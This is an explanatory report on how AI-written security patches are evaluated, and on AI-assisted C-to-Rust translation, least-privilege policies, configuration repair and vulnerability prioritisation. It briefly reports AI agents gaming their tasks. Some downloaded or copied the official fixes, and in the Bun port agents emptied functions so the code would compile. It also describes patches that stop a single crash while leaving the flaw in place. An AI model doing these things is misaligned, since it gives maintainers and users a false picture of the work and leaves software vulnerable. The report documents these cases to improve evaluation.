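SEC-bench, an older benchmark, consists of 300 publicly known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. It accepts any patch that stops the original proof of concept from crashing the program. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3 per cent of the tasks, but Shen and colleagues found reasons to distrust this score. In 81 per cent of its patches, Codex changed a function in the crash's stack trace. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed the vulnerability outside the functions in the trace, yet 64 per cent of Codex's patches for these tasks changed functions in the trace and passed.

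The model may also have seen the answers. The developers' patches for these vulnerabilities are public, and a model trained on them could reproduce one without working out what was wrong. To estimate how often this happens, Shen and colleagues compared the agents' patches with the developers' own, using a score they call DiffBLEU:

0.3 × matching word sequences + 0.3 × the same, with more weight on programming keywords + 0.2 × matching code structure + 0.2 × matching data flow

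The score ignores comments and the wording of error messages, and it distinguishes added lines from removed ones. Shen and colleagues counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75, a threshold that produced no false positives in their manual check. By this measure, an average of 25 per cent of the patches from three agents were memorised, compared with 11 per cent when the same three models saw only the vulnerable piece of code and could not run anything.

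Shen and colleagues suggest that agents see more of the surrounding code, which helps the model recall the old patch. But agents can also test their work, so at least part of the difference may arise because they find the right fix more often. That fix could match the old patch without the model recalling it, since there may be only one natural way to write a missing length check. The companies keep these models' training data secret, so nobody outside them can settle the question. Either way, a high score on old public bugs is weak evidence that an agent can diagnose a new one.

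### How PatchBench works

PatchBench, published in September 2026, is an attempt to remove both shortcuts. It has 213 tasks from 32 open-source C and C++ projects. All are based on real past vulnerabilities that the developers fixed outside every function in the crash's stack trace. Shen and colleagues also required that, of all the functions in the call chains leading to the fix and to the crash, at most half appear in both chains. The results therefore describe bugs that are harder than average to trace.

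To make memorised patches useless, Shen and colleagues moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project. They reversed the developers' patch to get a change that reintroduces the flaw, and searched for the newest version to which that change still applied. They then rewrote the code around the flaw without changing what it does, by renaming variables, rewriting loops, swapping blocks of code and sometimes moving a condition into a new function. For the image library, this would mean removing the length check from this year's version and rearranging the copying code so that the old one-line patch no longer fits.

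Shen and colleagues also checked every developer patch by hand. They dropped tasks where the patch did not address the root cause. More often, the patch was sound but included unrelated changes, which they removed. With these precautions, the share of memorised patches fell to nearly zero.

Each task also needed more inputs than the one original PoC. A directed fuzzer spent ten minutes generating inputs that followed the PoC's path through the program up to some branching point and then diverged. An ordinary fuzzer ran for another ten minutes to reach other parts of the code. Shen and colleagues ran all the inputs on both the flawed program and the correctly patched one. Inputs that crashed only the flawed program became the crashing set, and those that crashed neither became the benign set. The directed fuzzer found a median of 33 new ways to trigger each vulnerability, against 4 for the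 ordinary one.

An agent solves a task only if its patch stops the crash for every input in the crashing set and passes three checks of the program's behaviour. The benign inputs must cause no sanitizer errors and produce the same final output as in the correctly patched program, and the project's own tests must still pass.

### What the agents achieved

Eleven agents attempted the tasks without web access and with a normal budget of $5 per task. The table shows seven of them, including the AI Cyber Challenge's three prize-winning systems, which Shen and colleagues ran with current models. OpenHands is an open-source framework for agents.

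| Agent | Stops the original PoC | Stops the whole crashing set | Preserves behaviour | Solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
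| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

The eleven agents stopped the original crash in 83.1 per cent of tasks on average, but solved 45.3 per cent. A benchmark that only replayed the PoC would have overstated their success by a factor of 1.83. It would also have ranked some of them in the wrong order. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped the original crash in 96.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 77.9 per cent for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but solved slightly fewer tasks.

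Every agent failed on the same 67 tasks, almost a third of the total. When Shen and colleagues raised Codex's spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, its success rate rose only from 59.2 to 61.5 per cent.

The competition systems did worse than general coding agents running the same models. Their designers had built in workarounds for the weaknesses of older models, and some of those workarounds now limit the systems. For example, one of the patching agents in Atlantis can change only a single function per patch. RoboDuck scored low for a different reason. It lets the model end a run without a patch when confidence is low, and a maintainer is better off with no patch than with a wrong one. About 64 per cent of the RoboDuck patches that stopped the original crash were also correct, slightly more than the 61 per cent for Codex.

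These results are for models from mid-2026, and models have been improving quickly. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* repeated an earlier test on the 63 vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge final. The best general agents in early 2026 patched about 45 correctly, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the 2025 test.

### How a wrong patch stops a crash

Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed PatchBench's other tests. In 41 of them, it added a check or a similar safeguard close to the crash, as the agent did in mruby. In a typical case, from the chemistry library RDKit, Codex enlarged one list just before the program would have written past its end, but other crashing inputs carried the same bad values into different lists.

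Sometimes a patch removes the vulnerability but breaks part of the program. Assimp, a library that reads 3D models, had a loop that could skip a face of a model without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented an overflow but changed the number of faces and the layout of the model. In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, Buttercup stopped an overflow by deleting the block that extracted information about encrypted connections. Less often, an agent adds a check so broad that it rejects valid inputs.

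Ordinary tests miss many of these errors. Leaving out the comparison of final outputs would have raised the agents' success rates by 8.1 percentage points on average. Eighteen of Codex's patches failed only that comparison, and when Shen and colleagues examined them by hand, all 18 were wrong. Meta's earlier *AutoPatchBench* (2025) combined further fuzzing with a comparison of the values inside individual functions. Shen and colleagues consider this comparison too strict, because two programs can reach the same result through different intermediate values.

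PatchBench's tests also miss some incomplete fixes. A manual review found that 7.1 per cent of the Codex patches that passed every test still left part of the root cause in place, which would lower Codex's success rate to about 55 per cent. OpenAI gave money for the research and its model came first, but the tests are automatic and the benchmark is public, so others can check the ranking.

### What the maintainers' tests add

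When maintainers fix a bug, they often write a new test to check that the program behaves as it should. Researchers at Northwestern University used such tests to judge machine-written patches for 112 real security bugs in 84 projects, written in C, C++, Go and Rust. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that patches from Opus 4.7, the newest of the three Claude models the researchers tried, stopped the crash in about 90 per cent of cases but passed the maintainers' tests in only about 61 per cent. About a third of the patches that stopped the crash were therefore wrong by the maintainers' standard.

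One of the bugs was in the web programming language PHP. A patch in the style of the maintainers' fix corrects the faulty logic. Another patch instead reports an error whenever the inputs look unusual, which also breaks calls that PHP is supposed to accept. Both pass PHP's existing tests, and only the test written for the fix distinguishes them. The researchers call a patch that hides a flaw like this "strictly worse than no fix at all", since everyone then believes the problem is solved.

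The Northwestern and PatchBench results agree quite closely, although the two groups chose their bugs differently and used different tests. But a maintainer's test can also reject a good patch. In one case the agent wrote a correct fix, but the test it added clashed with the maintainers' test file, so the benchmark recorded a failure. Results also depend on the agent's instructions. Telling it how to build and test the program raised its success rate on the C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points.

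Maintainers may not want a patch even if it passes all the tests. The evaluation organisation METR found this for general programming tasks in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR adds that the models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and that better prompting could probably remove many of the problems.

The Northwestern researchers also found agents looking up answers instead of working them out. With web search enabled, one agent downloaded the official fix within its first four actions. Another searched the project's history, found an earlier fix for a related bug and copied it almost line for line. In an early version of the test setup, an agent opened a configuration file that led it to the correct patch. A sensible programmer would search the history too, and doing so is a problem only for measurement,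 because a new vulnerability has no existing fix to find.

Researchers deal with this cheating in several ways. PatchBench turns off web access and changes the code. *CVE-Bench* gives the agent a short list of tools for reading, searching and editing files and running Python tests, but no general command line, which an agent could use to search the project's history or the web. This makes cheating harder but the test less realistic, since a programmer would normally have a debugger and other tools. A third method is to let the agent work freely and discard the runs in which it cheated. The password-manager company 1Password used this method in a study that became the main public argument about machine-written patches.

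### The dispute over 1Password's results

The company's new research team published *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* in August 2026. In the study, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities, including one in the Chrome browser and a Linux kernel vulnerability known as Copy Fail. They chose difficult cases. Each official fix involved several files, functions or code paths, and the vulnerabilities had become public too recently for the models to have learned the fixes in training.

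Each model made 540 attempts per vulnerability. The researchers varied the working conditions, from a single attempt to free exploration, and used nine different prompts, some of which contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. This produced 6,480 patches, and 6,080 remained after the researchers removed 400 for which the model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0 per cent of the LLM-written patches fixed the vulnerability cleanly. Another 20.1 per cent fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour. The remaining 53.9 per cent left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. The share of clean fixes was 31 per cent with accurate guidance and 15 per cent with wrong guidance.

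More than a third of the patches that did fix the vulnerability were fragile, because they blocked access to the dangerous code but left it in place. In Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, user input could reach a component that would execute it as a command. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input. A proper fix would replace the component with a restricted one, so it would no longer matter which characters got through.

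Trail of Bits, the maker of Buttercup, called the study misleading in September. Wheeler summarises its objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test, and the models ran at their default level of reasoning rather than the highest. By Trail of Bits' own count, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86 per cent) blocked the exploit supplied with the task. Wheeler adds that news reports often left out that the study covered only complex vulnerabilities.

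The figures of 86 and 26 per cent are compatible because they measure different things. Trail of Bits counted patches that stopped one known attack, which it says is not the same as a full repair, whereas 1Password counted patches that stopped all known attacks and changed nothing else. PatchBench found a similar but smaller gap. The objection about the prompts is stronger, because an average over good and deliberately bad instructions depends on how many of each the researchers included. The 26 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often these models succeed in normal use. But the bad instructions cannot explain the whole result, since accurate ones raised the rate by only five percentage points.

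Other objections concern the grading, which was done by the two models under test, each judging its own patches and the other's. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique by Davi Ottenheimer, points out that by the paper's own account these grades matched human judgement only 65.9 per cent of the time. As a reference for Copy Fail, the graders received only the original official fix, which contained a small counting error that the kernel's maintainers corrected in their next change. The models repeated the error in 248 patches, and the graders identified it in 24 of them.

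These grading errors made the models look better than they were, though Ottenheimer treats them as proof that the headline figures are false. The reported share of patches that introduced a new vulnerability was 4.5 per cent, and counting the missed errors would nearly double it. For the Chrome flaw, the graders also accepted as clean many patches that had only moved the problem elsewhere. At least for these two vulnerabilities, the true share of clean fixes was probably lower than reported. Ottenheimer also quotes a figure from the August paper, a 65.0 per cent success rate with correct guidance, which is more than twice the 31 per cent on 1Password's updated page. If the higher number is right, bad prompts matter far more than the page suggests.

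flyingpenguin is on firmer ground about the missing comparison with people. The study did not ask human programmers to fix the same bugs under the same conditions, so nobody can say whether 26 per cent is bad. In the two projects where the paper does mention human fixes, the first one was defective both times. Two cases are far too few for a rate, but they are a useful reminder that complex patches are hard for everyone.

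Hussain (2026) criticises FLAWED's scholarship in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*. FLAWED claimed there was very little earlier work, did not cite even AutoPatchBench, and called comments from three people in the industry "peer review".

1Password released its software and data with the study, so others can check the results. In response to later criticism, 1Password says it wanted to imitate developers' real working conditions, with default settings, limited budgets and sometimes wrong information. It accepts that these conditions may have held the models back. The title of its post now specifies "complex, novel" vulnerabilities, but its research page gives the 54 per cent figure for "AI-generated patches" without that qualification.

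Both companies have something to gain. 1Password used the study to launch its research team. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on a project that writes patches for open-source software, and one of the two models tested was OpenAI's. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed changes in the first week, and the 1Password paper used two of the project's patches as an example of what can go wrong. Everyone who wrote the 1Password paper had previously worked at Trail of Bits, as had Hussain.

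Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 patches that its engineers had written, largely with the help of AI agents, and that maintainers had accepted. It found 21 regressions, meaning new defects that broke something that used to work. Sixteen affected how the software functioned, four affected building or testing it, and one made it slower. None weakened a security protection. There was about one regression for every six accepted patches, even after engineers and maintainers had looked at them. The review did not measure how many of the patches fully removed the original flaw.

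### What formal proof can add

A formal proof covers every input, whereas all the evidence so far comes from running programs on a limited number of them. Someone writes a specification, which states precisely what the code must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code does it. For the image library, a proof could establish that no file makes the copying code write past its 64 bytes, which no amount of fuzzing can establish.

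But a proof only shows that a patch meets its specification, which may leave out things the program needs to do. A patch that threw away every caption would also never write past the 64 bytes. In mruby, checks in all the argument-reading routines might be enough to prove that the virtual machine never mistakes a plain value for an array, but the program would still give wrong answers whenever the first argument was a real array. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe how the compiler and the virtual machine pass arguments to each other, so whoever wrote it would have to find the rule that the original programmers got wrong.

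Proving one part of a program correct also doesn't show that the rest is correct. In February 2026 the company Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs, which are known for their verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) records CE Labs' reply that none of the bugs was in the verified part. Both statements can be true, but the libraries' users are also exposed to bugs in the unverified code.

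### A checklist for accepting a patch

When 1Password asked Anthropic to comment on its results, Anthropic recommended checking patches by running them as well as reading them, and leaving the final review to experts in the code. The steps below follow that advice, roughly in order of increasing effort.

1. Run the PoC on the original program, on the patched program, and again after removing the patch. It should fail, pass and fail again. Trail of Bits calls this a three-arm proof. The last run makes it unlikely that some other change, for instance in the test setup, stopped the crash.
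2. Write down in one sentence the rule that the flawed code breaks, and check that the patch restores it. For mruby, the rule is that the compiler packs the arguments whenever the virtual machine expects an array. Be suspicious of a patch that only changes functions in the stack trace, adds a check just before the crash, or deletes code.
3. Look for other ways to trigger the flaw. A directed fuzzer that starts from the PoC can find dozens in ten minutes. A person can also try neighbouring features by hand, such as assigning to part of an array when the PoC used a string.
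4. Run the project's existing tests, then add one that describes what the program should do with the affected inputs. Somebody who knows the project should write it, because an agent that has misunderstood the bug will probably misunderstand the test as well.
5. Compare the program's output before and after the patch on many harmless inputs. Without a correct version to compare with, a difference may be either damage or part of the fix, so someone has to explain each one.
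6. Follow the changed code to the features that depend on it, and look for regressions in a running copy of the software. Trail of Bits has released a tool for this, which raised 25 per cent fewer false alarms than an agent simply told to look for regressions. It also left some known regressions unconfirmed, so a clean result is not conclusive.
7. For small pieces of code where a failure would be very costly, consider a formal proof. Read the specification as carefully as the patch, and test everything the proof does not cover.
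8. Let a person who understands the code decide, with the results of all these steps at hand. If nobody can explain why the patch works, reject it, even if every test has passed.

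## What can be hardened automatically besides individual bugs?

A patch fixes one known bug, but some kinds of hardening also protect against bugs that nobody has found yet. Rewriting the image library in a safer language would stop every write past the end of reserved memory, including those no tester has triggered. Restricting what the mail program may do would limit the damage an intruder could do through it. Many break-ins exploit an insecure setting rather than faulty code, and a machine could find and correct such settings. Machine learning also helps organisations decide what to fix first, since they can't fix everything at once.

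### Translating C into Rust

In C, programmers must keep track of memory themselves. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, estimates that memory errors account for roughly 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities in critical software such as Chrome and Windows. Rust, a newer language, does much of this tracking for programmers. Its compiler rejects code that might use memory after releasing it, and the finished program stops with an error instead of writing past the end of an array. The 5,000-byte caption would then cause a crash at worst. Crashes can still be expensive, and Wallach attributes an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 to a Rust program that stopped when it encountered a missing value.

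Rust also lets programmers do things the compiler cannot check, such as following a raw memory address or calling a C library, in blocks marked "unsafe". Older translators like c2rust convert C by fixed rules and put nearly everything in such blocks, so the resulting Rust is hardly any safer than the original C.

DARPA's TRACTOR programme, which Wallach manages, is meant to do better. Its goal, according to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, is to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer. Six teams began work in June 2025. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes one team's approach, in which language models write the new code while symbolic program analysis guides and checks the work. Early in 2026, Wallach thought it was too soon to say that any team was winning, and that translating the code was easier than getting evidence that the old and new programs are equivalent.

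*TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) explains how MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the programme's independent evaluator, tests whether a Rust translation behaves like the original C program. Each C program comes with test cases that record what it received (arguments, input, environment) and what it produced (output, error messages, return code, changed files). Given the same inputs, the Rust version has to produce the same results. The teams see some of the programs six months in advance and others not at all. Okhravi and colleagues acknowledge that passing shows only that the programs agree on the tested inputs.

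It is not always clear what the translation should reproduce. The C standard allows a program to do anything after certain errors, including a write past the end of an array. An exact translation of the image library would keep the overflow and therefore the vulnerability, while a safe one would behave differently from the original. Okhravi and colleagues leave known cases like this out of the automatic scoring. They regard a silent change in behaviour as the worst outcome, but don't settle whether it is better to keep the flaw or to stop with an error.

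The laboratory also measures how much of the new code is unsafe. It counts the operations that need an unsafe block, because a block can also contain any amount of harmless code. The count cannot show whether an operation was necessary. For example, a Rust library that replaces a C library needs some unsafe code to offer the same C interface. But one team's translation contained a safe function and an unsafe wrapper that did all the work itself and never called the safe function.

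### How good the translations are

Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, translated six interpreters (programs that run code written in another language), each 6,000 to 23,000 lines long. Their system, Reboot, first removes features from the C program until very little is left. The JavaScript interpreter, for instance, could then only print a fixed piece of text. Agents translate this minimal version, then restore the features step by step and test the program after each step. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours, cost $460 to $1,780, and needed human help at most 11 times, for about five minutes each time.

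All six translations passed every test the agents had been given, but only 62 to 92 per cent of the tests the agents had not seen. Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into the JavaScript interpreter before translating it, and the translation removed the memory errors among them. Most of the translated programs took about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long to run.

Automatic translation typically fails by producing code that behaves wrongly on untested inputs. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) re-tested the published output of eleven translators, the only ones of 34 surveyed for which both the original C and the Rust translation were available in a form suitable for the test. All eleven had faulty translations in their published output. Hassnain found 160 defects, 93 of which caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs.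 In one translation of the Unix tool tail, the command to print the last three bytes of a file printed the last three lines.

The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. For 81 of these, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the defect. One translator, VERT, used a formal verifier, but in 21 faulty translations that passed, the verifier never reached the comparison it was supposed to make. Hassnain's tests found no defect in most translations, with only 48 of the 305 VERT functions and 6 of the 286 files from another translator, FLOURINE, shown to be defective. There are probably more defects, because the tests caught only 20 to 91 per cent of the bugs planted to measure how well they worked, depending on the translator.

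A better check is differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new programs on the same generated inputs and looks for differences. Google's security team used it when they rewrote giflib in Rust with AI; giflib is a C library for GIF images. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the Rust version was as fast as the original, though the translation still needed human oversight.

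### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, was written in Zig, which like C leaves memory management to the programmer. Many of Bun's bugs were memory errors. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents port all 535,496 lines to Rust in eleven days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July, describes the port in detail. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and the port relied on an unreleased Anthropic model, so the company had an interest in a good result.

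Sumner first spent about three hours with the model working out how to express Zig patterns in Rust. For each file, one agent then wrote the translation and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. Up to 64 agents worked at a time. At one stage, the agents got functions to compile by emptying them. Sumner added a rule for the reviewers and let the agents redo the work, and the problem stopped within hours.

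Bun was unusually well suited to this because its tests are written in TypeScript, so the same suite, with more than a million individual checks, could run on both the Zig and the Rust version. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all platforms, with none skipped or deleted. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line. Wallach quotes an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines of old software, or $1,000 per line. The Bun figure is far lower, though it leaves out Sumner's time and the years of work behind the tests.

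Sumner lists 19 known regressions that the tests still missed, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but works differently. In Zig, an assertion (a check that some condition holds) is an ordinary function, so code inside it always runs. The Rust equivalent that the agents chose disappears from release builds, the versions meant for users. One assertion contained a step that updated a list of files, so the feature worked in debug builds but broke in release builds. In another case, the port carried over a counting error from the Zig code. The old program could have written past the end of a list without anyone noticing, but the new one crashed.

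About 4 per cent of the 780,000 lines of Rust are inside unsafe blocks, which are often a single line that calls a C or C++ library. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), an AI-generated review, counted 13,365 of these blocks a week after the merge and estimated that about 9,300 could be removed. The other 4,000 or so would remain, many because Bun will keep using those libraries. The percentage somewhat understates the risk, because some functions are wrong but not marked unsafe, and programmers have little reason to be careful when they call them. The audit recommends repairing these functions first.

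### Allowing a program only what it needs

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions its work requires. The part of the mail program that draws previews has to read a file and produce a picture, but it doesn't have to start other programs or open network connections. If the operating system blocks both, an attacker who exploits the caption flaw controls a process that can do very little.

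Few people know exactly what access a program needs, but a tool can learn this from the program's behaviour. The tool records the program's system calls (requests to the operating system, for example to open a file), its network connections, or its use of cloud permissions, then writes a policy that allows what it recorded and denies the rest. The simplest version lists the recorded actions, but a learned model can generalise from them, for instance by recognising that 300 file names follow one pattern, or that a new web server will need the same permissions as the existing ones.

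Suppose a company records its payroll program for 90 days from 1 April:

| Action | Seen in the recording? | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Read the staff database | Daily | Allow |
| Write to the payslip folder | Monthly | Allow |
| Connect to the bank | Monthly | Allow |
| Read last year's archive | No | Deny |
| Connect to the tax authority | No | Deny |

The policy works until 15 January, when it blocks the program from reading the archive and sending the yearly tax statements. With luck, the program reports an error and an administrator adds the two missing permissions. But if the code treats an unreadable archive as empty, the job may appear to succeed without sending anything.

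Amazon's tool for writing cloud policies from activity logs looks back at most 90 days. A 90-day recording that starts on a random date has about a 25 per cent chance (90/365) of including a job that runs once a year. If a company has ten such jobs on unrelated dates, the chance of recording all ten is about one in a million. A full year of recording would cover scheduled jobs but not emergencies. The program that restores backups may not run for years, and when it does, a missing permission is especially harmful.

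One remedy is to let the policy log violations for a while before it blocks anything. Another is to analyse the program's code as well as watching it run, since the January job is in the code all year. Confine, a research tool from 2020, does this for containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. In a test on 150 public containers, it could deny more than half of the containers at least 145 of 326 Linux system calls, which put 51 known flaws in the Linux kernel out of reach. Code analysis tends to allow too much, though, because it permits whatever the program could conceivably do, including features nobody at the company uses.

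### Correcting insecure settings

Many organisations now describe their servers, networks and permissions in text files, known as infrastructure code, and a tool sets up the real systems to match. Insecure settings are much easier to find in these files, because a scanner can check them against a list of rules and flag, for example, a storage folder that anyone on the internet can read or a container that runs with administrator rights. Such scanners existed long before language models, but people still had to write the fixes.

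LLMSecConfig, a research tool from 2025, uses a language model to write the fixes. The model receives the file, the scanner's warning and relevant documentation, and works in the same loop as GitHub's Agentic Autofix, with the scanner checking each attempt. The tool repaired about 94 per cent of 1,000 real configurations for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, and it seldom introduced new problems. However, these results were measured with the scanner, so the repair rate has the same weakness as rerunning a static analyser on patched code, and it does not show that the corrected systems still worked.

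Automatic hardening typically fails when the model applies a generally sound correction that doesn't suit the particular system. A common rule bars containers from writing to their own file systems, but a program that stores temporary files there will crash if the model enforces it. A publicly readable folder may be a leak, or it may hold the pictures for the company's website. The configuration file often looks the same in both cases, so the model would need information about what the owner intended.

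Some automatic corrections to settings can delete data. Terraform, a widely used tool for infrastructure code, cannot switch on encryption for certain existing Amazon databases. If a model changes the encryption setting from "false" to "true", Terraform produces a plan that deletes the database and creates an empty, encrypted one. Terraform shows the plan before carrying it out, so the danger is greatest where a company has also automated the approval.

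### Deciding what to fix first

Somebody has to test and install every update, which takes time even if a machine wrote it. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites one study in which attackers had exploited only about 5 per cent of known vulnerabilities and another in which companies fixed about 16 per cent of theirs each month. At that rate, companies could in principle fix the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, if they knew which ones to choose.

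Most rank them with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10 by fixed criteria. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. It covers the CVE list, the public register of known vulnerabilities. Its model learns from data on past attacks, and *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) lists network sensors and decoy machines among the sources. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the inputs include the vendor, the age of the vulnerability, words in its description, its CVSS ratings, online mentions and any published exploit code. The scores are updated daily, so if somebody publishes an exploit for the image library, its EPSS score can rise within a day, while its severity stays the same.

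Policies based on CVSS and EPSS can be compared on three measures. Effort is the share of all vulnerabilities that a policy selects for fixing, coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that it selects, and efficiency is the share of selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploited. *Introducing EPSS v4*, from Empirical Security, the company that builds the model, compared a policy of fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more with an EPSS threshold chosen to give about the same coverage. The CVSS policy had 50.7 per cent effort, 74.6 per cent coverage and about 6 per cent efficiency. The EPSS policy had 6 per cent effort and 47 per cent efficiency.

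For an organisation with 1,000 typical vulnerabilities, the severity policy means fixing 507, of which about 30 are exploited. Those 30 are 74.6 per cent of the exploited vulnerabilities, so there must be about 41 exploited vulnerabilities in all.

| | CVSS 7 or higher | EPSS |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities to fix | 507 | 60 |
| Fixes that matter | about 30 | about 28 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities left open | about 11 | about 13 |
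| Fixes per exploited vulnerability covered | about 17 | about 2 |

The small difference in coverage probably comes from rounding in the published figures. EPSS reduces the work by nearly 90%, but both policies leave about a quarter or more of the exploited vulnerabilities open.

These figures are for version 4, released in March 2025. The current version, from 15 June 2026, scores more than 318,000 vulnerabilities. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it got 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random ranking would get about 0.025 and perfect ranking 1.

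EPSS version 4 did less well in an independent test. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) looked at each vulnerability 30 days after publication, excluded those already listed as exploited, and had EPSS and CVSS each pick 5 per cent of the rest. They then counted how many of the picks entered the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days. For vulnerabilities published between mid-March and December 2025, EPSS caught 16 of 40 and CVSS caught 5. For the first quarter of 2026, EPSS caught 3 of 11 and CVSS caught 4, but there were too few cases to tell which system was better.

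CVSS did badly in 2025 partly because it gives so many vulnerabilities the same score. Of its 1,919 picks, 1,678 came from a group tied at 9.8, and Martinuz and Ceravolo had to choose among them by publication date. Even the luckiest choice would have caught only 9. In both periods, more than half of the vulnerabilities that later entered the catalogue were on neither list. EPSS probably looks better in Empirical Security's comparison because that comparison includes flaws that attackers have used for years, which are easy to predict.

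New attacks are harder to predict, though EPSS sometimes gives early warning. The score of one vulnerability published in December 2025 rose from 0.035 after a week to 0.638 after a month, and the vulnerability entered the catalogue only in March. But the security company Nucleus Security studied 22 vulnerabilities that showed early signs of exploitation, and found that the median change in their EPSS scores was 121 times larger after they entered the catalogue than before.

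EPSS also does not account for how much damage an attack would do or how well a particular organisation has protected itself. A 2 per cent chance of exploitation may be acceptable on a test machine but far too high on a server that controls a hospital's ventilators. Organisations therefore often combine EPSS scores with severity ratings and knowledge of their own systems.

### Noticing and undoing mistakes

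| Method | Typical mistake | When somebody notices | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation to Rust | Wrong result on an untested input | Perhaps months later, when a user checks the result | Fix the new code, or return to the old program if someone still maintains it |
| Least privilege | A rare but necessary action fails | Usually at once, but only when the action is first needed | Add the permission, in minutes |
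| Configuration repair | A service breaks or a database disappears | Usually soon after the change | Restore the old file, and the data from a backup |
| Exploit prediction | Attackers use a flaw with a low score | After the attack, if anyone detects it | Raise the priority, though the break-in has already happened |

Mistakes in least-privilege policies are the easiest to correct, because a refused action leaves a log entry and the fix is one more line in the policy. A configuration change is about as easy to reverse unless it destroys data. Code translation is the hardest to reverse, because developers soon add features to the new version that the old one lacks. A wrong prediction about which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit is easy to change but the hardest to notice, because a vulnerability wrongly ranked low looks like the thousands that attackers will ignore.

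The table covers mistakes that eventually cause trouble. Each method can also leave too much open, such as an unnecessary unsafe block, a permission nobody uses, or an exposed folder that the model classified as intentionally public. As with any missed flaw, nobody complains about these mistakes until somebody finds them.

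## How do learned systems block and contain attacks on running software?

Patches, safer languages and tighter settings leave some flaws open, and attackers may exploit one before anybody fixes it. Run-time defences block or contain attacks while the software is running. A classifier can reject a file, message or web request before a program processes it. If an attack gets through, a containment system can cut the affected machine or account off from the rest of the network. Researchers are also training systems that learn a whole defence strategy by trial and error, though so far almost entirely in simulators.

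### Judging a file before it runs

Many malware classifiers work without running the file. They first convert it to a list of numbers, called features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 3.2 million files, with 2,568 features for each Windows program. The features include the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, whether the file contains any of 76 text patterns, and details of its digital signature.

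Each training file also needs a label. Joyce and colleagues took theirs from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. When a new file looked harmless, they waited at least a month so that the products' detection could be updated. They labelled a file malicious if five or more unrelated products flagged it and harmless if none did, and discarded the rest. The discarded files are probably the hardest to judge, so a classifier is likely to do better on this dataset than on a company's real traffic.

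The classifier consists of 500 small decision trees, trained one after another so that each corrects some of the errors of those before it. Together they give every file a score, which the system compares with a threshold. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless files, the classifier caught 94.48 per cent of the malicious ones. All the test files were newer than the training files, by up to twelve weeks.

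*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) quotes figures for an older classifier trained on files from 2017. It caught over 98.2 per cent of malware at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and about 93 per cent at 0.1 per cent. Using a stricter threshold to cut false alarms by nine tenths therefore raised the share of malware missed from about 2 per cent to about 7 per cent.

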